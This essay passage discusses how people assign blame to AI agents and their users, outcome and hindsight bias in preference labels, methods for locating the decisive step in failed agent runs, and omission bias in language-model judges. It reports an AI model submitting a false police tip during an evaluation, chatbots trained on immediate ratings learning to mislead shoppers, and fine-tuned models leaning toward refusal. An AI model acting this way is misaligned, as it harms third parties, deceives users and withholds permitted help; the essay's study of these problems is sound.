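Henry's blame in the medium-agency version fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when the researchers added the developer, while the AI's didn't change reliably. Henry's blame fell even though he now had a chance to stop the hack and went shopping instead. This contrasts with the experiments on cars, in which people blamed the human who failed to step in. Participants may have thought that a driver should watch the road but someone who asks an assistant to make money needn't watch the screen. But the researchers added the developer and the shopping trip together, so the study can't show how much blame Henry would have received if they had added only the shopping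 trip.

The fifth study left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and a separate tool, which carried them out. With medium agency, people gave the tool slightly more blame than the language model (79.3 against 69.9). Henry's blame was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the story described a single AI system. He had done the same thing in both stories, so describing more parts of a system may lead people to blame its user less.

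Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have given everyone a high score. Other ways of asking can make blame seem to move more than it does. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo studied how people assign blame when they see an AI as having a humanlike mind. According to *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Scimex's summary of the research, people blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

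### A false tip to the police

A 2026 case shows how many chances people can have to prevent a mistake. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form with a false statement that it might have information about a case.

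Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, nearly three months after the model submitted it. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) also reports that the police said Anthropic didn't inform them for months.

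Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. The model could have left the form alone. Anthropic could have run the exercise on copies of web pages or blocked the model from submitting forms, and someone could have noticed the tip in July. The company said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, addressing both the model's behavior and the conditions that allowed it.

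The police pointed to the delay, although a faster report would not have prevented the tip. They may have seen the company's failure to notice and report the tip as a separate wrong, which would be reasonable because the company had a duty to find out what its model had done. They also said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. One police department's response to one incident is not evidence of how people generally assign blame.

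### When an override is a fair ground for blame

Suppose the remote operator of the delivery robot has a brake button, and the robot knocks down a pedestrian while the operator does nothing. We can easily imagine the operator pressing the button. Whether that is a fair reason to blame them depends on what they knew, how much time they had and what their job was.

It is fair to blame the operator if the screen showed the walker ten seconds before the accident, the operator was responsible for only one robot, and they were looking at their phone. In that case, they had a duty to watch and enough warning and time to act.

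Suppose the warning came one second before the accident, but anyone would need three seconds to understand it and brake. Pressing the button in time would have prevented the accident, and it is easy to imagine the operator doing so, but nobody could have reacted that fast. It is also easy to imagine the operator stopping the robot when there was no sign that anything was wrong, but that would have been a lucky guess.

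The operator might also be too slow because of something that happened earlier. If they came to work after a night without sleep, we can blame them for that choice. If the company gave them 40 robots to watch at once, it made the button useless and should take the blame for relying on it. The company could have hired more operators or kept the robots off the ridge track.

An operator who could have pressed the button in time may still have been right not to. Suppose the robot handles walkers better than the operator does, and stopping suddenly on the narrow track is itself dangerous. If the operator saw nothing unusual about this walker, leaving the robot alone was the better decision, even though it ended badly. That would change if the operator could see something the robot had missed, such as a child about to run onto the track.

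## How knowing the outcome changes which step is faulted

An operator who was right to leave a robot alone may still look careless after the robot hits someone. Two biases could explain this. Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, so a person with this bias can accept that nobody could have foreseen the accident and still think less of the operator. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning it, which leads people to think the operator should have seen the accident coming.

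Both habits matter for feedback on AI agents because people often judge an agent's work after learning whether it succeeded. If the task was long, they also have to decide which step to fault.

### The original experiments

In a 1988 study of outcome bias, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students read about medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and increase his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died, even though they understood that they had all the information the doctor had. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

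In the gambles, students also rated a decision more highly when the rejected option would have ended badly. The matched trips in the commuting experiment showed a similar but less certain tendency.

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on hindsight bias used little-known historical events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read a description with four possible outcomes, and some also read that one of them had happened. They then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Different groups read about different outcomes, so their higher estimates couldn't all have been right.

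### A lottery ticket

Preference models disagree about whether luck should count. Regret leaves it out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare regret with the change-in-expected-return model, which keeps it:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

This measures how much the agent's prospects improved or worsened over the clip, for whatever reason. It also equals luck (the actual result minus the expected one) minus regret.

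Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 points and has a 1-in-100 chance of winning 100 points. Buying it loses 1 point on average, so the best decision is not to buy. The clips below end after the draw but before the winner collects the prize.

| Clip | Partial return | Luck | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing ticket | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Winning ticket | −2 | 99 | 98 | 1 |

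A labeler who follows regret prefers the clip without a ticket 73% of the time, whether or not the ticket wins. A labeler who follows the change in expected return prefers the clip without a ticket 88% of the time when the ticket loses, but almost always prefers the clip with the ticket when it wins. Changing preference with the outcome isn't a mistake if the question is which position the labeler would rather be in, but it is outcome bias to conclude from a win that buying the ticket was a good decision.

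Luck averages out to zero over many draws, but it can still distort training because a preference label doesn't record how much better one clip was than the other. Over many draws, the labeler who counts luck would choose the ticket 12.8% of the time, picking 12% of the losing tickets and nearly all of the winning ones. If the prize were 300 points, buying a ticket would gain 1 point on average, but the labeler would still choose it 12.8% of the time because they were already choosing nearly every winner. In both cases, an algorithm that assumes people judge by regret would estimate that buying a ticket loses about 1.9 points.

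It isn't clear which formula describes people better. The two formulas are identical when nothing is random, so the labels that Knox and colleagues collected on a map without randomness support both equally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added tunnels that send the van to a random place on the map. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close, wherever it comes out. But that experiment had only ten people per group, and it was designed to test whether the wording of the question could change people's labels.

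### Near misses and accidents

Research on blame gives more direct evidence that outcomes matter. *The Blame Game*, by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment with six emergencies, but reports results for different levels of harm. Each participant read every emergency with three endings. In one scenario, a child runs out from between two parked cars and the vehicle swerves. It either narrowly misses the child and hits nothing, crashes into a parked car, or crashes into a parked car and the passenger suffers minor injuries.

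Blame rose with the severity of the outcome. Severity accounted for about 40% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 1.5% for whether the driver was a human or a machine. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each participant saw all three outcomes but only one kind of driver. Participants blamed the machine more than the human only when there was damage, not after a near miss.

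Outcome bias may not explain all of this. The researchers asked how much the driver was to blame *for the outcome*, and after a near miss there is little to blame anyone for. A driver who swerves into a parked car may also have steered worse than one who hits nothing. Comparing the two kinds of accident is a cleaner test because they differ only in the injury. Participants also trusted the driver less as the outcome got worse, even though the trust question was about future driving.

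A developer who learns about an agent mainly from complaints could therefore get a distorted picture of its behavior. If a delivery robot cuts the same blind corner on 100 trips and hits someone once, people may angrily report the accident but none of the other 99 trips, even though the robot made the same decision each time.

### The latest event or the first cause

When several events led to a bad outcome, people's "if only" thoughts depend on how the events were connected. Byrne describes a game from a 1990 study by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram. Two players each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails, so both lose. People expect Laura to feel more guilt and get more blame, even though a different toss by either player would have made the coins match.

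Like the exceptionality effect, this preference for the latest event disappears when the story supplies another alternative. In another version, the first player tosses heads, but a technical hitch stops the game. After the restart, the first player tosses tails and the second tosses heads. People now imagine the first player tossing heads again.

When each event causes the next, people tend to imagine the first one not happening. Byrne cites 1987 research by Gary Wells, Brian Taylor and John Turtle for this pattern. In her example, Mary is on her way to a sale when she has to wait at a pedestrian crossing, which then gets her stuck in a traffic jam. People imagine that she didn't have to wait at the crossing, rather than that there was no traffic jam.

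If people judge agents the same way, the step they fault will depend on whether they think the earlier steps caused the later ones. Suppose a robot misreads an address, drives to the wrong building and delivers the parcel late. People will probably fault the misreading, because it led to everything else. But if the robot starts late because of a slow battery and later picks a blocked road, the two delays are unrelated, and people will probably fault the choice of road, perhaps even if the battery caused the longer delay.

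### Labeling the decisive step

Developers want to know which step went wrong so that they can fix it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for teams of agents built on language models. It uses a but-for test, under which a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

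Their definition keeps the steps before the mistake the same and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this assumes a perfect agent from that point on, as the regret model does. Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn, immediately corrects it, and later drops its parcel in a river. If we correct the turn and everything after it, the parcel arrives. The harmless turn would then count as decisive and would get the label because it came first. The researchers can't have intended this, since they also say that not every mistake leads to failure.

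The people who labeled the failures were instead told to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, with some allowance for subjectivity. That mistake needn't be the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome.

Three experts together spent about 84 hours labeling 184 failures. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and some disagreement remained when they voted on each other's uncertain cases. They then discussed these cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels don't show how often people working independently would have picked the same step.

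Language models did poorly at matching the labels. They were best at finding the responsible agent when they read the whole record at once, with 53.5% accuracy. They were best at finding the decisive step when they read one step at a time, but their accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. Giving the model the correct answer to the original task raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5% in runs of at most ten steps, but didn't help in longer runs.

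Newer research has found problems with the labels as well as the models. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents and defined the decisive step as the point of no return, after which the correct actions can no longer achieve the goal. They replayed each run to look for this step and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable, and by convention the label went on the point where it stopped. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in the data they examined, but it did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed point of no return.

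Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro dataset contains 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the errors that caused failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that inserted errors can leave traces. For two of the agent systems in that dataset, a simple classifier found the error in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each step in isolation and so couldn't check whether the step contradicted an earlier one. In another dataset, the same kind of classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while two language models each found 54.5% of the natural ones.

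### One failure, four answers

Several methods have explicit rules for choosing which step to fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step that introduces an error from later steps that only pass it on or expose it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a language model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but didn't.

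Suppose a robot has a parcel for flat 14, but rain has smudged the label.

1. The robot reads the number as 41.
2. It drives to the building.
3. It passes flat 14, where the customer's name is on the door.
4. It gives the parcel to the resident of flat 41, who keeps it.
5. It reports a successful delivery.

| Rule | Step |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction leads to success | 1 |
| Earliest step where the robot had enough information to do better | 3 |
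| Point of no return | 4 |
| Last step | 5 |

People who see these events as a chain would probably choose step 1, as would anyone using the rule that picks the earliest correction. But the robot could hardly have read the smudged label correctly. Once we know that the right number was 14, it's easy to think the robot should have known it too. The rule about information guards against this form of hindsight bias if whoever applies it can set aside what they learned later.

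When mistakes are unrelated, the labeling rules break ties in favor of the earliest, but people tend to imagine undoing the latest. A company that asks users what went wrong may therefore get different answers than a company that pays trained annotators, even if everyone reads the same record.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Replaying a run can test a diagnosis without relying on anyone's label. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a language model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement action for one step. The software restores the situation just before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

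This method differs from the literal definition of a decisive error because the same imperfect agent continues after the correction. If the robot would drop the parcel in the river anyway, correcting its earlier wrong turn gets no credit. The researchers also kept only failures that the agent usually repeated, which removes most cases of bad luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with luck similarly, by running a step again and measuring the change in the whole distribution of outcomes.

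The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although the differences between models weren't reliable. Five runs were not repaired by any model. When the researchers forced a strong model to make its repair at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the last step is often a poor place to repair a run even when it is a good guess at which step was labelled as the fault.

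Five models also supervised runs in real time. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing known failures but the worst of the five at live supervision. It scored 14.5 points lower live than afterward on the same runs.

Part of this gap may arise because a mistake is easier to find once you know there was one. But the live task was also harder because the supervisor hadn't seen the later steps, could intervene only before certain actions, and lost 5 points for each intervention. The result also concerns language models, so it can't show how large the gap would be for people. To measure hindsight bias in human annotators, researchers could give some of them records that stop before the outcome, mixed with records of successful runs.

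### Feedback after the consequences

Sometimes people judge badly because they don't know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer who wants 8K resolution may be delighted when the chatbot recommends a television that it says has it, and learn only after buying the television that the claim was false. Training a chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation therefore rewards it for making customers too optimistic.

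In the belief-based model, the rating depends on what the labeler expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. The proposed remedy is to simulate what the customer does and what follows before asking for feedback. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it uses the facts about the products and leaves out what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading anyone.

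The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated consequences. A language model was used in place of human labelers in both cases. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the simulated customers fell below zero.

They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for an item that had to meet a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the item they had bought met the requirement. The true utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable item and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The regret rate is based on buyers' choices to keep or return the item, so it differs from regret as the preference models define it.

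| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at the end of the conversation, but one had served them much better. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious faults, but weaker evidence about human feedback given in hindsight, because neither chatbot was trained on human feedback.

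### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

The shopping task also left little room for luck, because the chatbot could see whether an item met the requirement. But suppose the chatbot honestly recommends a reliable television, and the customer gets the one in 100 that breaks. Feedback given after the breakdown would punish good advice. The researchers' theory avoids this by averaging over many possible futures, but a labeler who sees only one simulated future faces the same problem as with the lottery ticket. Showing the labeler what happened to 100 simulated customers would help.

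An outcome that depends partly on luck can still be evidence of how the agent acted, if the labeler doesn't already know. Suppose a robot drives carelessly on 10% of its trips along the ridge track. It has an accident on 20% of its careless trips and 2% of its careful ones. Out of 1,000 trips, we would expect 20 accidents from careless driving and 18 from careful driving. Someone who knows only that there was an accident should raise their estimate of the probability that the robot drove carelessly from 10% to 53%.

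If people then watch a recording that clearly shows the robot driving carefully, they should no longer count the accident against it. The students who judged the heart operation were in this position because they already knew everything the doctor had known. Most people who judge an AI agent have less information than those students did, so a failure gives them some reason to think worse of it. How much worse depends on how often a careful agent would also have failed, which they can't learn from a single accident.

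## Should labelers' comparisons be modeled, steered or corrected?

Developers may know that labelers judge an agent by its routine, its supposed ability or its luck. They can build this habit into the preference model, or get labelers to compare clips the way the algorithm already assumes. They can also treat the habit as a bias and try to remove it, or keep it because it reflects something people reasonably expect of an agent.

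### Fitting the algorithm to the labelers

The main attraction of modeling is that labelers can answer in whatever way comes naturally. Developers can also reanalyze labels they collected years ago. Dandekar and colleagues cite 2021 work by Chan and others, who found that human irrationality can even help an algorithm infer rewards if the algorithm models it correctly.

Regret is a reasonable starting point for modeling labelers' comparisons. In three experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a control group said which path they preferred. They chose the path with less regret 69% to 73% of the time, and the path with the higher partial return 54% to 60%. Ties may exaggerate this gap, since many short clips earn the same reward. Regret also leaves more than a quarter of the choices unexplained.

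Developers could add other habits to the model, but they would need labels that can reveal them. Suppose a labeler rates the ridge track 2 points better than the street because they expect the delivery robot to drive perfectly, but takes off 1 point for any route unusual for that robot. If the robot usually takes the street, the ridge track's lead shrinks to 1 point, and the labeler prefers it 73% of the time instead of 88%. An algorithm that receives only the clips will estimate that the ridge track is 1 point better.

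Developers could solve this by showing similar labelers a robot that usually takes the ridge track. The ridge track would then lead by 3 points, and the algorithm could work out that the track is really 2 points better and that labelers deduct 1 point for breaking a routine. But the developers would have to suspect this habit before they could design the test.

People also differ, so any single formula will describe some of them badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that even if a model described labelers perfectly, developers might prefer another that needed less data or computing. The researchers therefore tried to change the labels to fit the model.

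### Three ways to steer labelers

As in the 2022 experiment with the delivery van, participants first learned what everything on a map was worth and then compared short clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could check how often people's choices agreed with a preference model and whether the labels led to good driving.

In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return with each clip, another saw the regret (labeled "opportunity cost" on the screen), and a third saw no number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but many evidently did.

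In the second experiment, the researchers taught participants to calculate either the "score so far" (the partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (the partial return plus the most the van could still earn). Both clips in a pair started in the same place, so the second score ranks them exactly as regret does. Participants labeled six practice pairs, studied a worked example, and labeled twelve more pairs with feedback. Halfway through these twelve, they learned which reasons to ignore. Then they labeled 50 pairs without help.

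The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage labelers to judge by partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage them to judge by regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table includes two follow-up experiments. Agreement is the share of choices that matched the target model's predictions for someone who never makes errors. The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving.

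| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, steered | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | Better |
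| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Question, map with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% | 69% | Better |
| Question, map with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

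Showing the number had a large effect, but developers can't do this in a real project. They would need the true reward function to calculate it, and if they had that function, they wouldn't need labels.

Training is more practical, and it produced statistically significant shifts toward both models. However, the researchers also changed the question for the trained groups. People trained in partial return were asked which path had "the highest score so far", so they were partly doing arithmetic instead of stating a preference.

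Labels from people trained to use partial return led to worse driving, even though those people followed the model more closely. This is probably because labels based on partial return can't be used to tell whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. Clips that reach the destination early help fix this, but the randomly generated clips included few of them. Driving improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such clips. Training people to follow a model therefore doesn't help much if the resulting labels leave the goal ambiguous.

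Changing the question takes little effort, but only the question about immediate outcomes reliably moved people toward the intended model. On the map with random tunnels, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage the change-in-expected-return model, which counts luck, but the labels moved reliably closer only to regret. Designers should test whether a question steers people as intended before relying on it.

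Apart from the first experiment, the groups were also very small. The statistical tests compared individual labels, but each person gave about 50 of them, so one or two unusual people could have had a large influence. The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the question experiment for poor understanding or attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the task itself.

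Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered whether the interventions only taught people more about the rewards. If so, they argue, the best-informed group's labels should have fitted both models better than the other groups' labels did. Instead, each group's labels fitted its own target model best. This is good reason to think the training did more than improve understanding, though it may also have done that.

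### When trained labelers moved to a new task

Labelers in a real project can't practice on a task whose rewards are known, so their training has to carry over to a new task. To test this, the researchers trained people on the delivery van task and then had them judge a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids and gold nuggets.

Training in partial return carried over to people's choices, but training in regret made no difference. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 for partial return) and rated themselves worse at working out the score they had learned (4.6 against 6.0).

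There may also have been little room for improvement. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, and the successful interventions had raised agreement only to 75% or 76%. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret quickly and intuitively instead of calculating it.

The labels from people trained in regret still led to better driving on the new task. The training may have improved the labels in a way the agreement score doesn't capture, or the result may have been luck. The researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at graphs, without a statistical test.

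### Whose standard ends up in the labels?

One objection to steering is that it replaces the labeler's standard with the designer's. If a labeler would have chosen the ridge track but picks the street because someone told them to count only the score so far, the label no longer records what they wanted.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that steering doesn't change people's underlying reward function, meaning what they want, but only how they turn it into choices. A labeler asked which path has better immediate outcomes still decides which outcomes are good. The researchers also argue that labels always depend partly on how developers collect them. Asking "Which path do you prefer?" is also a design choice, and it leaves labelers to guess whether to judge the decision, the result or the van's prospects.

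The reply is convincing for the experiments, mostly because the researchers supplied every reward and participants had no wishes of their own about the van. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether steering changes what people want, or whether it hides wants that the formula leaves out. Someone who dislikes risk may care a lot whether a gamble wins or loses. If they learn to judge only by regret, they will call the two outcomes equally good, and the algorithm will never learn that they dislike risk.

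How much this matters depends on the standard. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so participants taught regret were mostly learning to apply a standard they already accepted, while those taught partial return were more often asked to give labels they disagreed with.

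Developers could also ask labelers more than one question. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, labels based on partial return show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. An algorithm given the question that each label answered could learn both.

### Labelers who know they are training an AI

Labelers can also change their answers without being steered, because they know what the answers are for. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

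In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less.

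A second experiment added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as participants who expected to meet the AI themselves, and more often than the control group. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain the extra rejections well.

The change can also outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants who had trained an AI kept up their new behavior when they played again, even though they knew their answers would no longer train one.

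It is less clear why people do this. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so they may have acted more fairly because they felt watched. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports that the researchers didn't ask about motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggested that people may have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future.

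*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants trained an AI that would respond to offers. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected the offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected them.

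None of these experiments used preference labels, but labelers could easily act the same way. Someone who thinks the robot drove well on the ridge track may still choose the street because they don't want delivery robots there. An algorithm that assumes regret will wrongly rate the ridge track as a poor decision, although the trained robot will do what the labeler wanted.

Whether that is a problem depends on whose wishes the robot should follow. People disagree about what is fair, and some have bad aims. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Developers could at least tell labelers whether to judge what the agent did or to choose what it should learn.

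### Telling labelers what the agent can do

If labelers misjudge an agent's ability, developers could tell them what the agent can do. The experiment with the safe and unsafe driving videos suggests that even a short video can influence labels, but deciding what the video should show is harder.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief in terms of the best policy that training could produce from the clips people are labeling, not what the agent can do now. Identifying that policy may require what they call "oracle knowledge", such as exactly how the agent learns. They use the ideal belief in their proofs and don't suggest that developers estimate it.

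At the fork, the ridge track is better if the robot will earn more than 7 points from the track's far end. Suppose the robot earns 5 points from there today and will earn 8 by the end of training. A labeler who watches accurate videos of its current driving will prefer the street 88% of the time, which is the wrong choice for the trained robot. A labeler who knew how well it would eventually drive would prefer the ridge track 73% of the time.

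The robot's future ability also depends on the labels. Dandekar and colleagues note that labelers should assume perfect driving if they will give unlimited, error-free labels and the agent can learn any behavior. With fewer labels or a more limited agent, that assumption can be too optimistic. To tell labelers what to assume, a developer would therefore have to predict the result of training.

Some limits, such as the grip of a robot's wheels and its braking distance, don't change during training, so labelers can learn them once. For skills that do change, developers could state an assumption with each pair, such as "suppose the robot slips on one trip in 20", and store it with the label. As the robot improves, they could use the labels whose assumptions match its current skill. This would take more labels, though, and the fatigue among people trained in regret suggests that labelers might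 find it tiring to imagine several levels of skill.

### Removing a habit as a bias

The case for removing a habit is strongest when people reject it, as the students in the 1988 study did with outcome bias. If labelers also reject outcome bias, correcting their labels for it would bring training closer to their considered views.

Omission bias may be another such habit. People with this bias judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, perhaps partly because they find it easier to imagine undoing an action. Suppose a branch has fallen on the ridge track. Either moving it or leaving it could lead to an injury, but moving it is 1 point better on average. A labeler who takes 2 extra points off moving it, because the robot might actively cause harm, will prefer leaving it 73% of the time, and the robot will learn to leave it.

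Researchers can test for omission bias without deciding which choice is right. They describe the same choice twice, so that doing nothing leads to a different outcome each time. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, the friend waits for your instruction. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless you stop them. If you would neither give the instruction nor stop the friend, the deer lives in one version and dies in the other, which means you are choosing inaction rather than what should happen to the deer.

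### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Developers can also have a language model compare the clips. It doesn't get tired, and developers can give it the same instructions for every pair. But language models have their own biases, and some may come from training on human feedback.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people. In later studies, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people didn't. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help, and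 when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

To find where these biases come from, the researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, one had no fine-tuning, one was a chatbot, and one had learned from psychology experiments. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from chatbot fine-tuning, though they describe this as "some evidence". Chatbot training combines several methods, so the comparison can't show whether the models picked up omission bias from labelers. Developers who reward caution and refusals could produce the same result.

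Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios like the one with the deer.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
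| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each model family, the larger model was less likely to choose inaction both times. But six of the eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also selected scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate of choosing inaction both times was 30% on these scenarios, compared with about 12% on random samples of the ones they left out.

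The wording is also a problem because "no" always means inaction in the deer example and in the scoring. A model that tends to say "no" to everything, as Cheung and colleagues found, would therefore seem to have an omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction.

Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias and made their answers more consistent. But in some cases it made them more likely to choose action both times, which developers would count as an improvement if they measured only omission bias.

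AI judges can also be sensitive to formatting. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

These problems are easier to correct in a model than in a person. Developers can show a model every pair in both orders and several wordings, then discard the inconsistent answers, whereas a person would remember the first version. But this doesn't catch an error that stays the same in every wording, such as overestimating how well the robot drives. These studies tested moral dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model would compare clips of an agent.

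### Keeping the information in a habit

Developers should check what purpose a mental shortcut serves before removing it from a language model. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's shortcuts often work well, so choosing which ones to remove is an ethical decision. One criterion it suggests is how well the shortcut works in practice.

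Even omission bias can be hard to separate from good sense. Lee and colleagues worry that a model might advise letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advise against arranging the same operation for the same patient. But a scheduled operation usually means that a doctor has examined the patient and recommended it. Someone who knows less than the doctor has good reason to leave the existing plan alone in both cases. To count this as a bias, researchers have to make clear that the existing plan is not evidence about which choice is better.

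Similarly, people may want an AI agent to do nothing when it is unsure. If it leaves a file alone, its user can still delete the file later, but may not be able to recover a file the agent has deleted. Labels that favor inaction would then reflect a real difference in consequences.

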